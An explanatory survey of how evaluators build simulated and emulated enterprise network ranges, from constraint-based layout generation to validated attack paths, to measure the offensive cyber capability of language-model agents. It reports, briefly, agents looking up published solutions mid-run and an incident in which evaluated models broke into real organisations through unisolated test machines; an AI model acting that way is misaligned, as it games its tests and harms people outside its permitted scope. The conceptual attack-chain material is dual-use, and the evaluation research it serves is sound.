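# Simulated enterprise networks for measuring the offensive cyber capability of language-model agents

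## What a simulated network range is

A simulated network range is a closed network of virtual machines that an evaluator builds to observe attacks and can reset afterwards. Security professionals call it a cyber range, and for most of its history they have used it to train people. AI laboratories and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now also use ranges to measure what a language model can do as an attacker. They give the model control of one machine, set a target elsewhere in the network, and record how far the model gets. Laboratories use these measurements to help decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

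### The example network

The example throughout is the network of an imaginary company with seven hosts. A host is any machine with its own address on a network. A service is a program on a host that waits for other machines to connect to it, such as a website, a database or a remote login. The company divides its hosts into three subnets, which are groups of hosts that can reach one another directly. Routers and firewalls enforce a reachability policy, which specifies which hosts in one subnet may open connections to which hosts in another.

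| Host | Subnet | May open connections to |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Outer | Application server |
| Application server | Inner | Office machines, database server |
| Three office machines | Inner | Each other, application server |
| Database server | Data | Backup server |
| Backup server | Data | Database server |

Machines outside the company can reach the web server and nothing else. The goal is to read one record on the database server.

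An attack might begin with a command-injection flaw in the website, which lets a visitor submit text that the server runs as a command. Exploiting it gives the attacker a foothold, the first machine in the network under its control. The attacker still cannot reach the database, but a configuration file on the web server contains a password that also works on the application server. Using it to get onto another host is called lateral movement. The password gives access only to an ordinary account, which cannot read the files where the application keeps its database login. A misconfigured permission lets the attacker turn this into an administrator's account. This is privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on a machine one is already on. The attacker can now read the database login, use it to connect from the application server, and read the record.

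The attack path runs from the web server to the application server to the database server. Its length is three, counting the escalation as part of the second compromise. Each compromise requires certain capabilities and grants others, and those gained in one must meet the requirements of the next. In an example from *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who can only read files on a host cannot then use an exploit that requires running commands there.

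The office machines and the backup server are background hosts that the attacker can search or ignore, and they lie on no attack path. If the backup server holds a copy of the record, though, it may offer a shortcut, so the designer has to check for this. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes harmless services as a design principle, because most of the exploitable hosts in a real intrusion are not obvious at first. It also deliberately limits which machines can reach each other, so that the attacker has to work out which machine to go through and cannot just scan everything.

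### The agent and its loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, an evaluator wraps it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, some form of memory and a loop to act in. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), a set of 15 small hacking tasks, uses a simple loop. The first message describes the problem. The model replies with reasoning and a terminal action in an agreed format. The scaffold extracts the action, enters it in a terminal on a machine inside the test network, and returns the output as the next message. This repeats until the model finds the answer or runs out of turns. The scaffold resets the machines before the next run.

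On the example network, the agent might first scan for addresses that respond. The output lists one host with a website, and the next action fetches a page from it. The agent learns everything about the network from printed text like this. In a long run, the password from the web server must therefore still be in the text that the model can read, or in notes that the scaffold keeps, when it becomes useful many turns later.

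A range measures a model together with its scaffold. The 3CB experiments covered 14 models in 80 agent configurations, and small changes to the prompt or environment affected the results considerably. Liu and colleagues keep as much constant as they can by running different coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, through a common interface with matched prompts and step limits.

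### From puzzles to networks

The older way to test hacking skill is the capture-the-flag task, a format from human competitions in which the solver breaks into a system and retrieves a secret string, the flag. Most of these tasks are isolated puzzles. In 3CB's lateral-movement task, for instance, the agent takes over one open remote session to read one file. The agent is given its starting access, and no later step depends on the file.

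Evaluators have moved towards ranges partly because capture-the-flag puzzles no longer separate models once every new model scores near the top. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such puzzles, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). About a year later, its model Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of Cybench at the first attempt. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure and a rise in solve rates on capture-the-flag puzzles from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. OpenAI's solve rate on such puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*.

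The other reason is that even expert-level puzzles test skills "in isolation", in the words of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across several hosts and subnets. Jiang and colleagues measured the difference in their ranges, which have an entry weakness and two further hosts to take. Between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that got through the entry failed to finish the path.

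Some of that gap arises because the chance of failure accumulates with each step. If the two remaining hops were independent and equally hard, those failure rates would correspond to success rates of about 87% and 73% per hop, which does not look like a sharp drop. Even with a 95% success rate at each step, an agent would complete a thirty-step path only about one time in five. In a network, the agent also has to find the next host, carry credentials forward and work through a machine it has taken over, none of which a single puzzle requires. Jiang and colleagues point out that an exploit that works from the attacker's own computer can fail from a compromised host, because the host lacks a tool or because a network rule blocks the return connection.

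Evaluators still use small tasks alongside ranges. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular used three suites on the same OpenAI model: narrowly scoped challenges, multi-stage operations, and current off-the-shelf products with no planted flaw. This seems sensible, because it is often unclear from a failed run on a network which skill the model lacked.

### The five parts of a range

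A range has five parts, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing all of them. The layout covers the subnets, the hosts in them, and the rules for which hosts can reach which others. The host configuration is what each machine runs and contains, including accounts, files, protections and weaknesses. The goal is the state the agent must bring about, with some way to verify it. The action space is the set of moves open to the agent, from a fixed menu to a full command line. The budget limits time, turns or tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

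One example is Zero Energy, which AISI describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) as its hardest range to date. The details here come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network has three separate "forests" of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions: one for the corporate side of a fictional company, one for management and one for research. The hosts use single sign-on, sign or encrypt internal traffic, and run automated endpoint protection. The agent's goal is to recover the stored password hash of one administrator account in the research domain. It has network access but no credentials for the company's domains, and it works from a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools.

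Most ranges contain weaknesses that the designer planted, but the definition does not require them. AISI, for example, put no deliberate route to compromise into Zero Energy. That range also shows why layout has to be defined by what the routers enforce. Its designers intended the agent to take over the outward-facing hosts before reaching protected services, but a misconfigured router let it skip that step by forging connections that appeared to come from inside the network.

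Time and token budgets vary a lot between tests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues stopped runs on one platform after 60 minutes and set no cap on another. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in April 2026, and the model was still making progress at the limit. A low score under a tight budget may therefore reflect the budget as much as the model's capability.

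*Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) divides a range differently, into an execution environment, a set of roles, and a storyline that holds the goals and permitted actions. This scheme has a natural place for a defender, which the five parts above lack because a conventional range has no defender.

### Why let a program build the range

Building a range by hand takes a lot of work. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) describes how the author has to make infrastructure, vulnerable services, attack paths, planted files and success conditions agree with one another. The alternative is procedural generation, in which a program called the generator produces range instances from a specification and a random seed (a number that fixes every random choice, so that the same seed always gives the same network). A specification for the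 example network might require three subnets, a path of length three and four background hosts. One seed would yield the company above, while another would yield a company with different addresses and passwords and another class of weakness on the web server.

One reason to generate a new network is that a model may have seen a published challenge and its solution in training, or may look the solution up during the run. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list retrieving write-ups among their agents' behaviours. A newly generated network has no write-up, although a model may still know the individual weaknesses in it.

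Generation also lets an evaluator change one thing at a time. Jiang and colleagues place each of their attack chains in four networks whose backgrounds differ in size and make-up. If an agent finishes a chain in the small network but fails to finish it in the large one, the chain alone does not explain the failure.

Ten runs on a single hand-built range show how a model performs on that range but reveal little about how it would perform on another. Liu and colleagues provide 8 multi-host ranges, Jiang and colleagues 1,148 instances, and Skandylas and Asplund a dataset of 100,000 networks. But the 1,148 instances are 287 attack chains in four settings each, all based on five layout templates, so they provide far fewer than 1,148 independent pieces of evidence.

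### Simulators, emulated ranges and live networks

A simulator represents the network as data instead of running real software. The example network would be a table of seven rows, each recording whether the agent has discovered a host, controls it and holds its password. When the agent chooses "attack the application server", the simulator checks whether the conditions for the attack hold and, if they do, changes an entry. This takes almost no compute, so an agent can play an enormous number of rounds, but it can only take actions that the simulator's author thought of.

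An emulated range runs real operating systems and services in virtual machines or containers. Jiang and colleagues needed 16.2 minutes on average to set up one instance and run a first check that its attack path worked. On Zero Energy, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. Unlike a simulator, an emulated range lets agents find exploitable flaws that its designers did not plant. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested found such flaws, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a real application. Emulated ranges can still differ from real networks. AISI had to switch off a group of Windows protections in Zero Energy because they did not work well inside nested virtual machines.

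AISI, like many people, calls its ranges "simulations", but they run real software and are emulated ranges in the sense used above.

A live network is fully realistic, but evaluators cannot reset it or give the next model an identical one, and mistakes can hurt real people. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mention a test in which other researchers ran ARTEMIS, a multi-agent system, on a university network of 8,000 hosts, where it outperformed nine of ten human participants. Evaluations can also reach live networks by accident. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations because test machines that should have been isolated had internet access.

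### A short history

Ranges began as training grounds. *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues, 2020) names the US Department of Defense's National Cyber Range as the first publicly reported range, but notes that secret ones preceded it. Of the 44 ranges the review classifies by use, the largest group serves education and research. The review also summarises a 2013 survey of 30 systems, which had already found that simulated ranges, the cheaper kind, were easier to scale, while emulated ones were easier to validate.

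Autonomous attackers came next, in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in 2016. Competing programs attacked and patched software on a purpose-built, isolated network. Jiang, Choi and Ko (2020), in *Pandora*, reused the contest's operating system because its programs do not run on ordinary computers, so an attack tool that escaped could not infect them.

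Around the same time, researchers were training attackers and defenders by reinforcement learning, in which agents learn through trial and reward. Because this takes vast numbers of attempts, simulators such as CybORG and CyberBattleSim were the natural setting. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues criticize these environments for having tens of nodes at most, and argue that what agents learn from a fixed set of abstract actions does not carry over to real infrastructure.

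Language models can already use a terminal and don't need a million practice rounds, so emulated ranges became practical again as tests. AISI questioned models in chat in 2023, then moved to capture-the-flag tasks and later to ranges. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) included range exercises alongside its puzzles, and the best models solved half of them. In April 2026 AISI reported the first complete run through its 32-step corporate range. On 1 December it reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt.

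## Generating network layouts from constraints

Before a generator can produce many networks, someone has to specify the constraints that an acceptable network must meet. The example network has three subnets, named outer, inner, and data. For each ordered pair of subnets, the reachability policy either permits or forbids opening connections from the first to the second. There are six ordered pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible policies.

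The designer wants the agent to reach the data subnet through the inner one. The policy must therefore allow connections from outer to inner and from inner to data, and block those from outer to data. The other three permissions are free, which leaves 2³ = 8 policies. The imaginary company uses the one in which all three are off, though its real rules are narrower because they name individual hosts. Of the 56 policies that the constraints exclude, 32 let the outer subnet reach the data subnet directly, and the other 24 have no route from outer to data.

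A generator could also use no constraints and enable each permission with some probability p. Here is what it would produce at three values of p.

| p | Direct route to data | Route only through inner | No route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 3% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 13% | 7% |

The middle column is p²(1 − p), which peaks at about 15% when p is two thirds. So p is a poor difficulty setting on a network this small, because raising it mainly turns impossible networks into easy ones. Fixing the length of the route works better. With a fourth subnet there are 12 permissions and 4,096 policies. Requiring a route through all four subnets in a given order, with no shortcuts, fixes six permissions and leaves 64 policies, each of which makes the agent cross one more subnet than with three.

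### From specification to layout

Skandylas and Asplund start from a text file of a few lines, which in their example lists a layout type, three subsystems and three constraints. A subsystem is a group of hosts that together do one job, such as a website with its clients, or a login service. Two of the constraints tie the login service to the other two subsystems, and the third allows traffic between those two.

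Their program translates this file into the language of Alloy, a model finder. A model finder takes logical statements about objects and relations, plus a limit on size, and searches for every structure that makes all the statements true. It rewrites the statements as one large formula of true-or-false variables, and each solution is one network.

Most of the Alloy text is the same for every specification. It defines a valid layout, for instance by requiring that each subsystem connect to exactly one router. The translator adds a type and a required number for each subsystem, and a logical condition for each constraint. Alloy then returns all the layouts that satisfy both parts. These layouts are undirected graphs, so they do not distinguish "outer to inner" from "inner to outer". On the example network, the routing and firewall rules would have to set the direction.

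The generator supports only two layout types. In a flat network, every subsystem connects to a single router. In a collapsed-core network, the subsystems connect to several routers, which are linked to one another in a single layer. The layer is called "collapsed" because larger networks often split it in two. By contrast, the network of CIDeX 2025, a large defence exercise, has 41 computers and 5 network appliances in a tree of four compartments, according to *AEGIS* (2026).

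The paper is also inconsistent about flat networks. In the main text, all subsystems connect to the one router, but the Alloy listing in the appendix allows only one subsystem in a flat network. Running the listing as printed with three subsystems would therefore produce no flat networks. This kind of error is easy to notice, but a constraint that is too loose is harder to catch because the model finder then returns valid networks that the designer did not want.

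### Filling the subsystems

At this point each subsystem is still empty. To fill it, the generator looks up the subsystem's architectural style, a second text file that describes subsystems of that kind. The file lists the host roles (one web server, two clients), the features each role needs, and the software that can provide each feature. It also specifies which roles can reach which others and where an attacker first gets in.

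Alloy again finds every valid combination. For example, if a website can run on either of two web servers and either of two databases, those choices alone give four versions.

The generator adds weaknesses only after Alloy finishes. Each weakness belongs to a piece of software and has defined capabilities that it requires and grants. The routers can have weaknesses too.

### Locks and keys

The network now needs a goal and obstacles on the way to it. Skandylas and Asplund borrow their method from video games, where a locked door blocks the player and the key is somewhere they can already reach. In a network, the lock might be a firewall rule or a login, and the key might be a password or access token.

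The generator places locks first. It picks a router at random, picks some of that router's links, and puts a lock on them. To place the keys, it works as follows:

1. Remove all the locks, so that the network falls into separate pieces.
2. Choose one piece at random, and choose a subsystem in it as the attacker's starting point.
3. Find a lock on the border of the area the attacker can reach, and put its key in a random subsystem inside that area.
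4. Add whatever lies behind the lock to the reachable area, and repeat from step 3.

Each key is therefore reachable before its lock, provided there are as many keys as locks. The program takes the two numbers as separate inputs, so they could differ.

Suppose the example network has one lock between the outer and inner subnets and another between the inner and data subnets, and the agent starts in the outer subnet. The key to the inner subnet can only go on the web server. The key to the data subnet can go in the outer or inner subnet. If it is on the application server, the agent may have to escalate its privileges there to read it, as in the original example. If it is on the web server, the agent finds both passwords at the start and can skip the escalation. Both networks are solvable and have the same layout, but the second is clearly easier.

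A lock may also have no effect, because the generator chooses which of a router's links to lock at random. If an unlocked route leads to the same place, the agent doesn't need the key.

The generator then places the goals, where possible in subsystems that hold no key and are not the starting point. To ensure that the attacker can achieve the goal inside the chosen subsystem, it starts with the capabilities the attacker brings and goes through the list of possible attack steps. Whenever the attacker meets a step's requirements, the generator adds the capabilities that step grants. It repeats this until a full pass adds nothing new, then attaches the goal or key to one of the capabilities found this way.

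This procedure assumes that the attacker never loses a capability. The paper's simulator can break this assumption because its defender can reset a host or a lock, forcing the attacker to take it again. The paper acknowledges that, on real machines, the guarantee also requires a working exploit for every weakness, and that these exploits must not crash a host or cut a connection. In *Adversary Tactic Driven Scenario and Terrain Generation with Partial Infrastructure Specification*, the program instead generates the network and the attack story together, then uses an attack graph to check that the two match.

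### Two back ends and an evaluation without agents

The same scenario can run on virtual machines or in a simulator. The virtualised back end turns each host into a virtual machine, each router into a firewall machine, keys into files or database entries, and goals into flags. The simulator treats each attack step, or each whole sequence of steps, as one move that succeeds with a set probability. The user has to supply these probabilities and the cost of each move, so the generator does not fully determine how difficult a simulated run is.

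Skandylas and Asplund report that generating 25 networks took 46 seconds, while 125 took about 1,000 seconds. Most of the time went into placing locks, keys and goals across each network. The time for this step grew with the square of the batch size, so five times as many networks took 25 times as long. The published algorithms handle each network separately, so the implementation is probably the cause. At that rate, generating all 100,000 networks in their dataset as a single batch would take about 20 years, compared with about two days in batches of 25.

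They also count how many networks a specification allows. With five subsystems there are 27 layouts and 15,552 networks, and with twelve there are 19,974 layouts and about 11.5 million networks. At every size from five to twelve, there are about 576 networks per layout. If the generator filled each subsystem independently, this ratio should grow as subsystems are added. All subsystems of the same style therefore seem to get the same contents, in which case larger networks gain variety only from their wiring.

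They measure difficulty by the average number of attack steps needed to achieve all the goals. This number rises when the settings call for a larger network or for more locks or goals. But it counts all steps as equally hard, and they didn't run agents on the networks to test whether a higher count leads to more failures.

### A solver that returns one network

An older system uses constraints more to check a design than to generate variants of it. *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (Costa, Russo and Armando, 2020) presents a language for describing a range in detail, from disk sizes and operating systems to user accounts and firewall rules. The description can be partial, so a user can ask for a server with more than 200 GB of disk without giving an exact figure.

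The compiler turns each statement into a constraint on whole numbers, including addresses and times. It adds constraints for the available computing resources and for general rules, such as the rule that no two machines on a network share an address. The constraints then go to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether statements about numbers and functions can all be true together. If the solver finds values that satisfy every constraint, the system converts them into scripts that build the range on a cloud platform. If no such values exist, the description either contradicts itself or needs more resources than the author has. Running the solver again without the resource limits shows which problem it is.

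This guarantee is useful because it catches contradictions before anyone builds anything. However, solvers tend to return the smallest values that work. In the paper's example, a phone must leave a network before minute 40. The solver returns minute 1, and minute 0 would also have satisfied the constraint, even though the phone would then never have joined. Costa and colleagues say that designers may find the results simplistic, and they leave adding background machines to future work.

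They also leave attack paths to future work. An author can require that a host have a specific published vulnerability, and the system installs a software version that a public database lists as affected. The check does not show that an attacker can reach that host, or that taking it over would let them go further into the network.

### Templates and random sampling

The simplest alternative is to write the network by hand. NASim, a simulator widely used to train reinforcement-learning agents, reads a file listing the subnets, the links between them, the hosts and the firewall rules. Every link needs two firewall rows, one for each direction, according to NASim's *Creating Custom Scenarios*. The simulated network matches the file exactly, including any mistakes in it.

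NASim can also fill in a fixed template with four zones: the internet, an outer buffer zone, a sensitive zone and a user zone. NASim's *Scenario Generator* lists the settings, which include the numbers of hosts and services, a random seed, and a "restrictiveness" value that caps how many services may pass through the firewalls between zones, so a lower value is stricter. On the example network, a cap of one would mean that the agent had to break into the data subnet through a single service.

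*NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel et al., 2026) also samples the layout. Its generator spreads hosts over subnets at random and assigns operating systems and weaknesses. It then adds a vulnerable service to any subnet with no host that an attacker could get into, and makes sure that every target host has both a way in and a way to gain full rights. Finally, it allows each one-way connection between subnets with a set probability, called topology density. The exception is the internet, which may connect only to the outer buffer zone.

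Because permissions are one-way and randomly assigned, the agent cannot reach some subnets. A network with 40 hosts may have far fewer that the agent can ever attack. Simon and colleagues consider this an advantage because it mixes easy and hard networks in training. In a test it would be a drawback, because the number of hosts would no longer be a good measure of the problem's size.

### Networks written by a language model

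A language model can write a network file from a request in plain English. In *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations*, Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues (2026) tried this for NASim, discarding any file that failed consistency checks or that NASim could not run. The share of valid files was 40% when the model filled in a bare template, 55% with prompting alone, and 70% when the model edited a working example. These figures must be approximate, because 55% and 70% of the reported 25 attempts per method are not whole numbers.

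The most common problem was that firewall rules covered only one direction. A link in one part of the file requires two matching rows in another, and the model often wrote only one.

A file can pass such checks and still describe a network that no agent can solve. The sample file that Kampakis and colleagues print seems to do this. It declares nine links between subnets, but four of them have no firewall rows, which breaks the paper's rule for valid files. One of its two target hosts runs Linux, and the only step in the file that grants full administrator rights works on Windows. In the worked example in NASim's *Understanding Scenarios*, the attacker must gain those rights on every target. If the sample has the same goal, no agent can reach it.

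A conventional reinforcement-learning agent failed on this network and on three of the four others that the model wrote. Kampakis and colleagues attribute the failures to sparse rewards, but an impossible goal would explain at least this one. Attack scripts written by a language model reported success on the same network in 62% to 100% of runs, but they imitated the network in their own code, and the prompt had required them to print whether they had compromised it. Skandylas and Asplund's step-by-step capability check would be a better test because it would show which targets an attacker can take.

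A good repair process can greatly increase the share of valid files. Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCyTE*, had three models write files for CORE, a network emulator. Between 17% and 28% of the files were valid at the first attempt. When the model was only shown its error and asked for a fix, it often kept repeating the same corrections. They then had the model propose several explanations for each error, try a fix for each, and keep the best fix. With up to six rounds of this, 84% to 94% of files written from scratch were valid.

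Kampakis and colleagues also found that the model's later files got worse when they told it to fix an error and memorise the corrected file as a good example. They had more success when they used a fixed example and strictly rejected failures.

In the AgentCyTE test, a file is "valid" if it follows the format that CORE expects. A separate tool in the system makes every machine in a running network try to contact every other, which reveals whether the firewall rules work as the file specifies. This check is much stronger, but it does not show that an attack path exists.

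### When two networks differ for an agent

A generator can easily produce many networks, but they may not all be meaningfully different. Two networks can reasonably be counted as different if a plan that works on one would fail on the other or take much more effort there. Changing only the addresses and passwords does not make a network different in this sense, although it does stop an agent from replaying a memorised solution.

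The eight policies for the example network mostly fail this test too. They differ only in whether hosts further in may open connections back out. In a simulator where the agent only needs to move forward, all eight are equivalent. In an emulated range they can differ, because some attacks need the compromised machine to connect back to the attacker. If inner-to-outer connections are blocked, the application server cannot do this through the web server. The forward route is still the same under all eight policies. With four subnets there are 64 valid policies, but they also share a single forward route.

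Skandylas and Asplund measure variety by comparing the shapes of 100 network graphs and listing the software and weaknesses in each network. They find a lot of variation in both. Neither measure covers where credentials are stored. For example, moving the database password from the application server to the web server removes a step from the attack without changing the graph or the software. An extra branch of hosts changes the graph but may only give the agent a little more to search.

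The most direct evidence comes from Simon and colleagues, who trained agents at three topology densities and tested each at five, on new networks of the same size. Training density made no meaningful difference with 16 hosts. It mattered a great deal with 26 and 40 hosts, where agents trained on the sparsest networks did best at every test density. With 26 hosts, agents trained on a plain random sample of the densest networks solved 29% of the test networks on average, and a version with built-in memory solved 19%. Training methods that returned to the most instructive networks kept the version with memory above 90%.

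Layout can greatly affect what an agent learns, at least in large enough networks. Part of the effect is probably due to size, since an agent can reach more hosts in a denser network. Simon and colleagues varied only density, and their agents learned from scratch inside the simulator. A language model starts with knowledge of how company networks usually look, so it may be less sensitive to density and more sensitive to unconventional layouts.

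## Configuring hosts so that an attack path exists and works

A layout determines which hosts can connect to each other. Whether an attacker can get from one to the next also depends on what the designer puts on them: services in particular versions, accounts, stored passwords, permissions and ordinary files. This configuration makes the example network's attack path work:

| Host | Services | Contents that matter to an attacker |
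|---|---|---|
| Web server | Website | Command-injection flaw; configuration file with a password for the application server |
| Application server | Business application, remote login | Ordinary account that accepts the password; misconfigured permission; database login that only an administrator can read |
| Three office machines | Remote login, file sharing | Staff accounts, documents, mail |
| Database server | Database | The record |
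| Backup server | Backup service | Copies of files, but not of the record |

Small mistakes break this path. The account that runs the website must be able to read the configuration file, and the password in the file must still be valid on the application server. The database login must work from the application server's address. If any of these is wrong, no agent can reach the record, and evaluators cannot tell from a score of zero whether the path was broken or the agent lacked the skill. Other mistakes create shortcuts. For instance, if ordinary accounts can read the database login, the agent no longer needs to escalate its privileges.

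### Capability and runtime dependencies

Vulnerable hosts are easy to find, but putting one in each subnet does not guarantee a working attack path. Vulhub, a public collection, offers hundreds of containers that each run a service with a published vulnerability. When Jiang and colleagues gave each subnet a host with a randomly chosen weakness, their agent completed the attack in only 8 of 200 networks, even though it had a working procedure for every weakness.

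They explain such failures by two kinds of dependency. A capability dependency is something the attacker must already have gained, such as the ability to run commands on a certain host. A runtime dependency is a condition the attack procedure needs in order to work from the attacker's new position, where a tool may be missing or a firewall may block the return connection.

The capability condition is simple to write down. Let R(w) be the set of capabilities that weakness w requires, G(w) the set it grants, and C the set the attacker holds so far. Weakness w can come next on the path if

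R(w) ⊆ C

and after the compromise the attacker holds C ∪ G(w), plus anything that follows from it. On the example network, the attacker starts with only a connection to the website.

| Step | Requires | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection on the web server | Connection to the website | Running commands on the web server, and so reading its files and connecting to the application server |
| Reading the configuration file | Reading files on the web server | Password for the application server |
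| Logging in to the application server | Connection from the web server; password | Running commands there as an ordinary user, and so connecting to the database server |
| Privilege escalation | Running commands as an ordinary user | Administrator rights, and so the database login |
| Logging in to the database | Connection from the application server; database login | The record |

Each requirement appears among the grants above it, so the condition holds at every step. If the command injection is replaced with a flaw that only lets visitors read files, the attacker still gets the password but cannot use it, because only the web server can connect to the application server and the attacker cannot run anything on the web server. R(w) is then no longer contained in C at the third step, and the path ends.

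A blocked return connection instead breaks the path at runtime. For example, the designer might replace the password login with a flaw in the business application whose exploit needs a return connection. The attacker can reach the application, so the capability condition still holds, but the attack fails because the return connection is blocked.

Jiang and colleagues tie each capability to a host and an account, so running commands as the website's account doesn't count as being able to read an administrator's files on the same machine. Their full condition also requires that a test has confirmed the weakness, that its service fits the intended place in the network, that the earlier places are already filled, and that the weakness provides what the design requires from that place. It covers runtime dependencies that a program can check in advance, including whether return connections are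 blocked, but others only show up when the hosts run together.

### Testing each weakness on its own

Skandylas and Asplund's generator uses similar reasoning, but a person has to specify what an attacker needs to exploit each weakness and what they gain by doing so. Jiang and colleagues' system, RangeFactory, finds this out by running attacks. They call its first stage atomization because it turns each vulnerable environment into a self-contained unit for building attack paths.

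RangeFactory deploys one vulnerable service alone and sets a hidden objective that matches the vulnerability's known impact. An agent receives public material on reproducing the vulnerability, then attacks the service. A separate verifier checks whether the agent met the objective, instead of relying on the agent's claim of success. The agent then writes a guide to the attack, including any tools, files, logins or return connections it needed.

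Another agent takes over the foothold and tests which of six capabilities it provides: running commands, reading files, writing files, connecting to other hosts, obtaining a stored credential, and logging in with one. For example, to confirm that the compromised host can open connections, the agent makes it contact a designated address. When RangeFactory builds paths, it uses only the capabilities that a test has confirmed and ignores the agent's guesses.

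A few capabilities follow from others by fixed rules. An attacker who can run commands on a host can also read the files that the account may read and connect to whatever the host can reach. But the attacker gets a credential only if it is on that host and the account has permission to read it.

Of 257 candidate environments, 239 became tested units. The other 18 failed because build files were missing or the vulnerability did not reproduce reliably. The tested units cover 122 products, with vulnerabilities published between 2010 and 2026.

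### Composing a path

RangeFactory next places these units in network templates. Each template has three layers, with one empty slot per layer for a vulnerable host. With 239 units and no repeats, there are 239 × 238 × 237, or about 13.5 million, ways to fill the three slots. Setting up and first testing a range takes a reported average of 16.2 minutes, so one worker would need more than 400 years to try them all in a single template.

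The program therefore fills the slots in order, from the outside in, and checks the matching condition each time. If the first weakness gives the attacker no way to connect further in, the program drops that choice without trying the 56,406 ways of filling the other two slots. When more chains fit than it can test, it gives priority to those containing units it has not yet used.

| Stage | Started with | Kept | Share kept |
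|---|---|---|---|
| Testing single weaknesses | 257 environments | 239 units | 93.0% |
| Composition | 23,789 proposals | 1,840 candidate ranges | 7.7% |
| End-to-end validation | 1,840 candidate ranges | 1,148 ranges | 62.4% |

The 1,840 candidates are 460 attack chains in four networks each. RangeFactory kept 287 chains, each with all four of its networks. It probably accepted or rejected each chain's four networks as a group, since judging them separately would likely have left some chains with only two or three.

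### Running the whole attack

In the last stage, RangeFactory deploys the candidate range and checks that all hosts and services work. An agent then attempts the whole attack using the guides from the first stage, within 300 turns and one hour. The verifier checks a hidden objective on each of the three vulnerable hosts, in order. Jiang and colleagues accept the range only if the agent meets all three objectives.

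To see how much the earlier stages contribute, they built 200 networks with each of four methods and validated them in the same way.

| Basis for combining weaknesses | Passed environment checks | Agent completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| Descriptions of the vulnerability and service | 91.0% | 13.5% |
| Confirmed capabilities | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| Capabilities and recorded runtime requirements | 95.0% | 60.0% |

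The methods perform almost equally on the environment checks. A network can have every host running and every service responding but still have no usable attack path. The largest improvement came from confirmed capabilities, which suggests that a vulnerability's published description is a poor guide to what an attacker can do after exploiting it.

Even with the best method, the agent completed only 120 of the 200 candidates, although 190 passed the environment checks. It succeeded on 89 of those 190 at the first attempt. A diagnosing agent then examined the records of the 101 failures and attributed 77 to the way the agent had carried out the attack and 24 to real conflicts between the hosts. Retrying the 77 with the diagnosis recovered 31, while simply giving the agent another 100 turns recovered 14.

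The remaining 70 candidates seemed healthy, but the agent never completed them. If all 70 were impossible, a perfect attacker would score only 63% on a test using all 190 candidates. But 46 of the 70 had no known conflict, and some of them may just have been too hard for the validating agent. If only the 24 with conflicts were impossible, the perfect attacker would score 87%. Another model later solved 12 of 150 rejected ranges, so the accepted set is somewhat biased towards paths that the original validator could follow.

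RangeFactory also stores the conflicts it finds so the composing program can avoid them. Of the 24 conflicts, 21 came back in the next batch without this record, compared with 8 when it was used.

Jiang and colleagues audited a random sample of 150 accepted ranges. In 146, the vulnerability still had its original impact, and in 142, the recorded requirements and capabilities matched what happened in the attack. A wrong record may mean that a step gives the attacker more or less capability than the designer thinks, but the range is still solvable, since an agent has already solved it.

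A completed attack shows that a path exists, but it doesn't rule out an easier one, and the audit did not look for shortcuts. Still, this is much stronger evidence than is available for most ranges. AISI's Zero Energy had no planted path to test in advance, so until someone broke in, a score of zero could have meant that the range was either very hard or impossible.

Validation took 26 minutes of machine time per accepted range, including the time spent on rejected candidates. But the method has so far produced a fairly narrow kind of range. All the hosts are Linux containers, all the paths are straight chains of three published vulnerabilities, and there are no Windows domains. The example network's path would not quite fit, because after the website it depends on stored passwords and a bad permission.

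### Building from a catalogue

ScenarioForge, by Acosta and colleagues, includes more of this kind of material. A language model turns a written request into a structured draft of the network and its challenges. Ordinary code then looks up each item in a catalogue of what the range can run. The catalogue holds 294 Vulhub containers and 85 small programs that generate challenge material such as configuration files, chat logs and logins. If an item has no match, the system stops and reports which one, so it will not deploy a nonexistent service that the model included in the draft.

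The draft also records what each step needs from earlier ones, and the system rejects any draft where a step needs something that no earlier step supplies. In one scenario, a chat service gives the participant access to a host, and a second service supplies a file from that host. The participant submits the file to a third service, which returns the address of the next target.

After deployment, ScenarioForge tests the firewall rules. If a step requires the participant to go through a certain host, the connection from that host must succeed, and connections from a sample of other hosts must fail. In the example network, the application server must be able to reach the database server, but the web server and the office machines must not.

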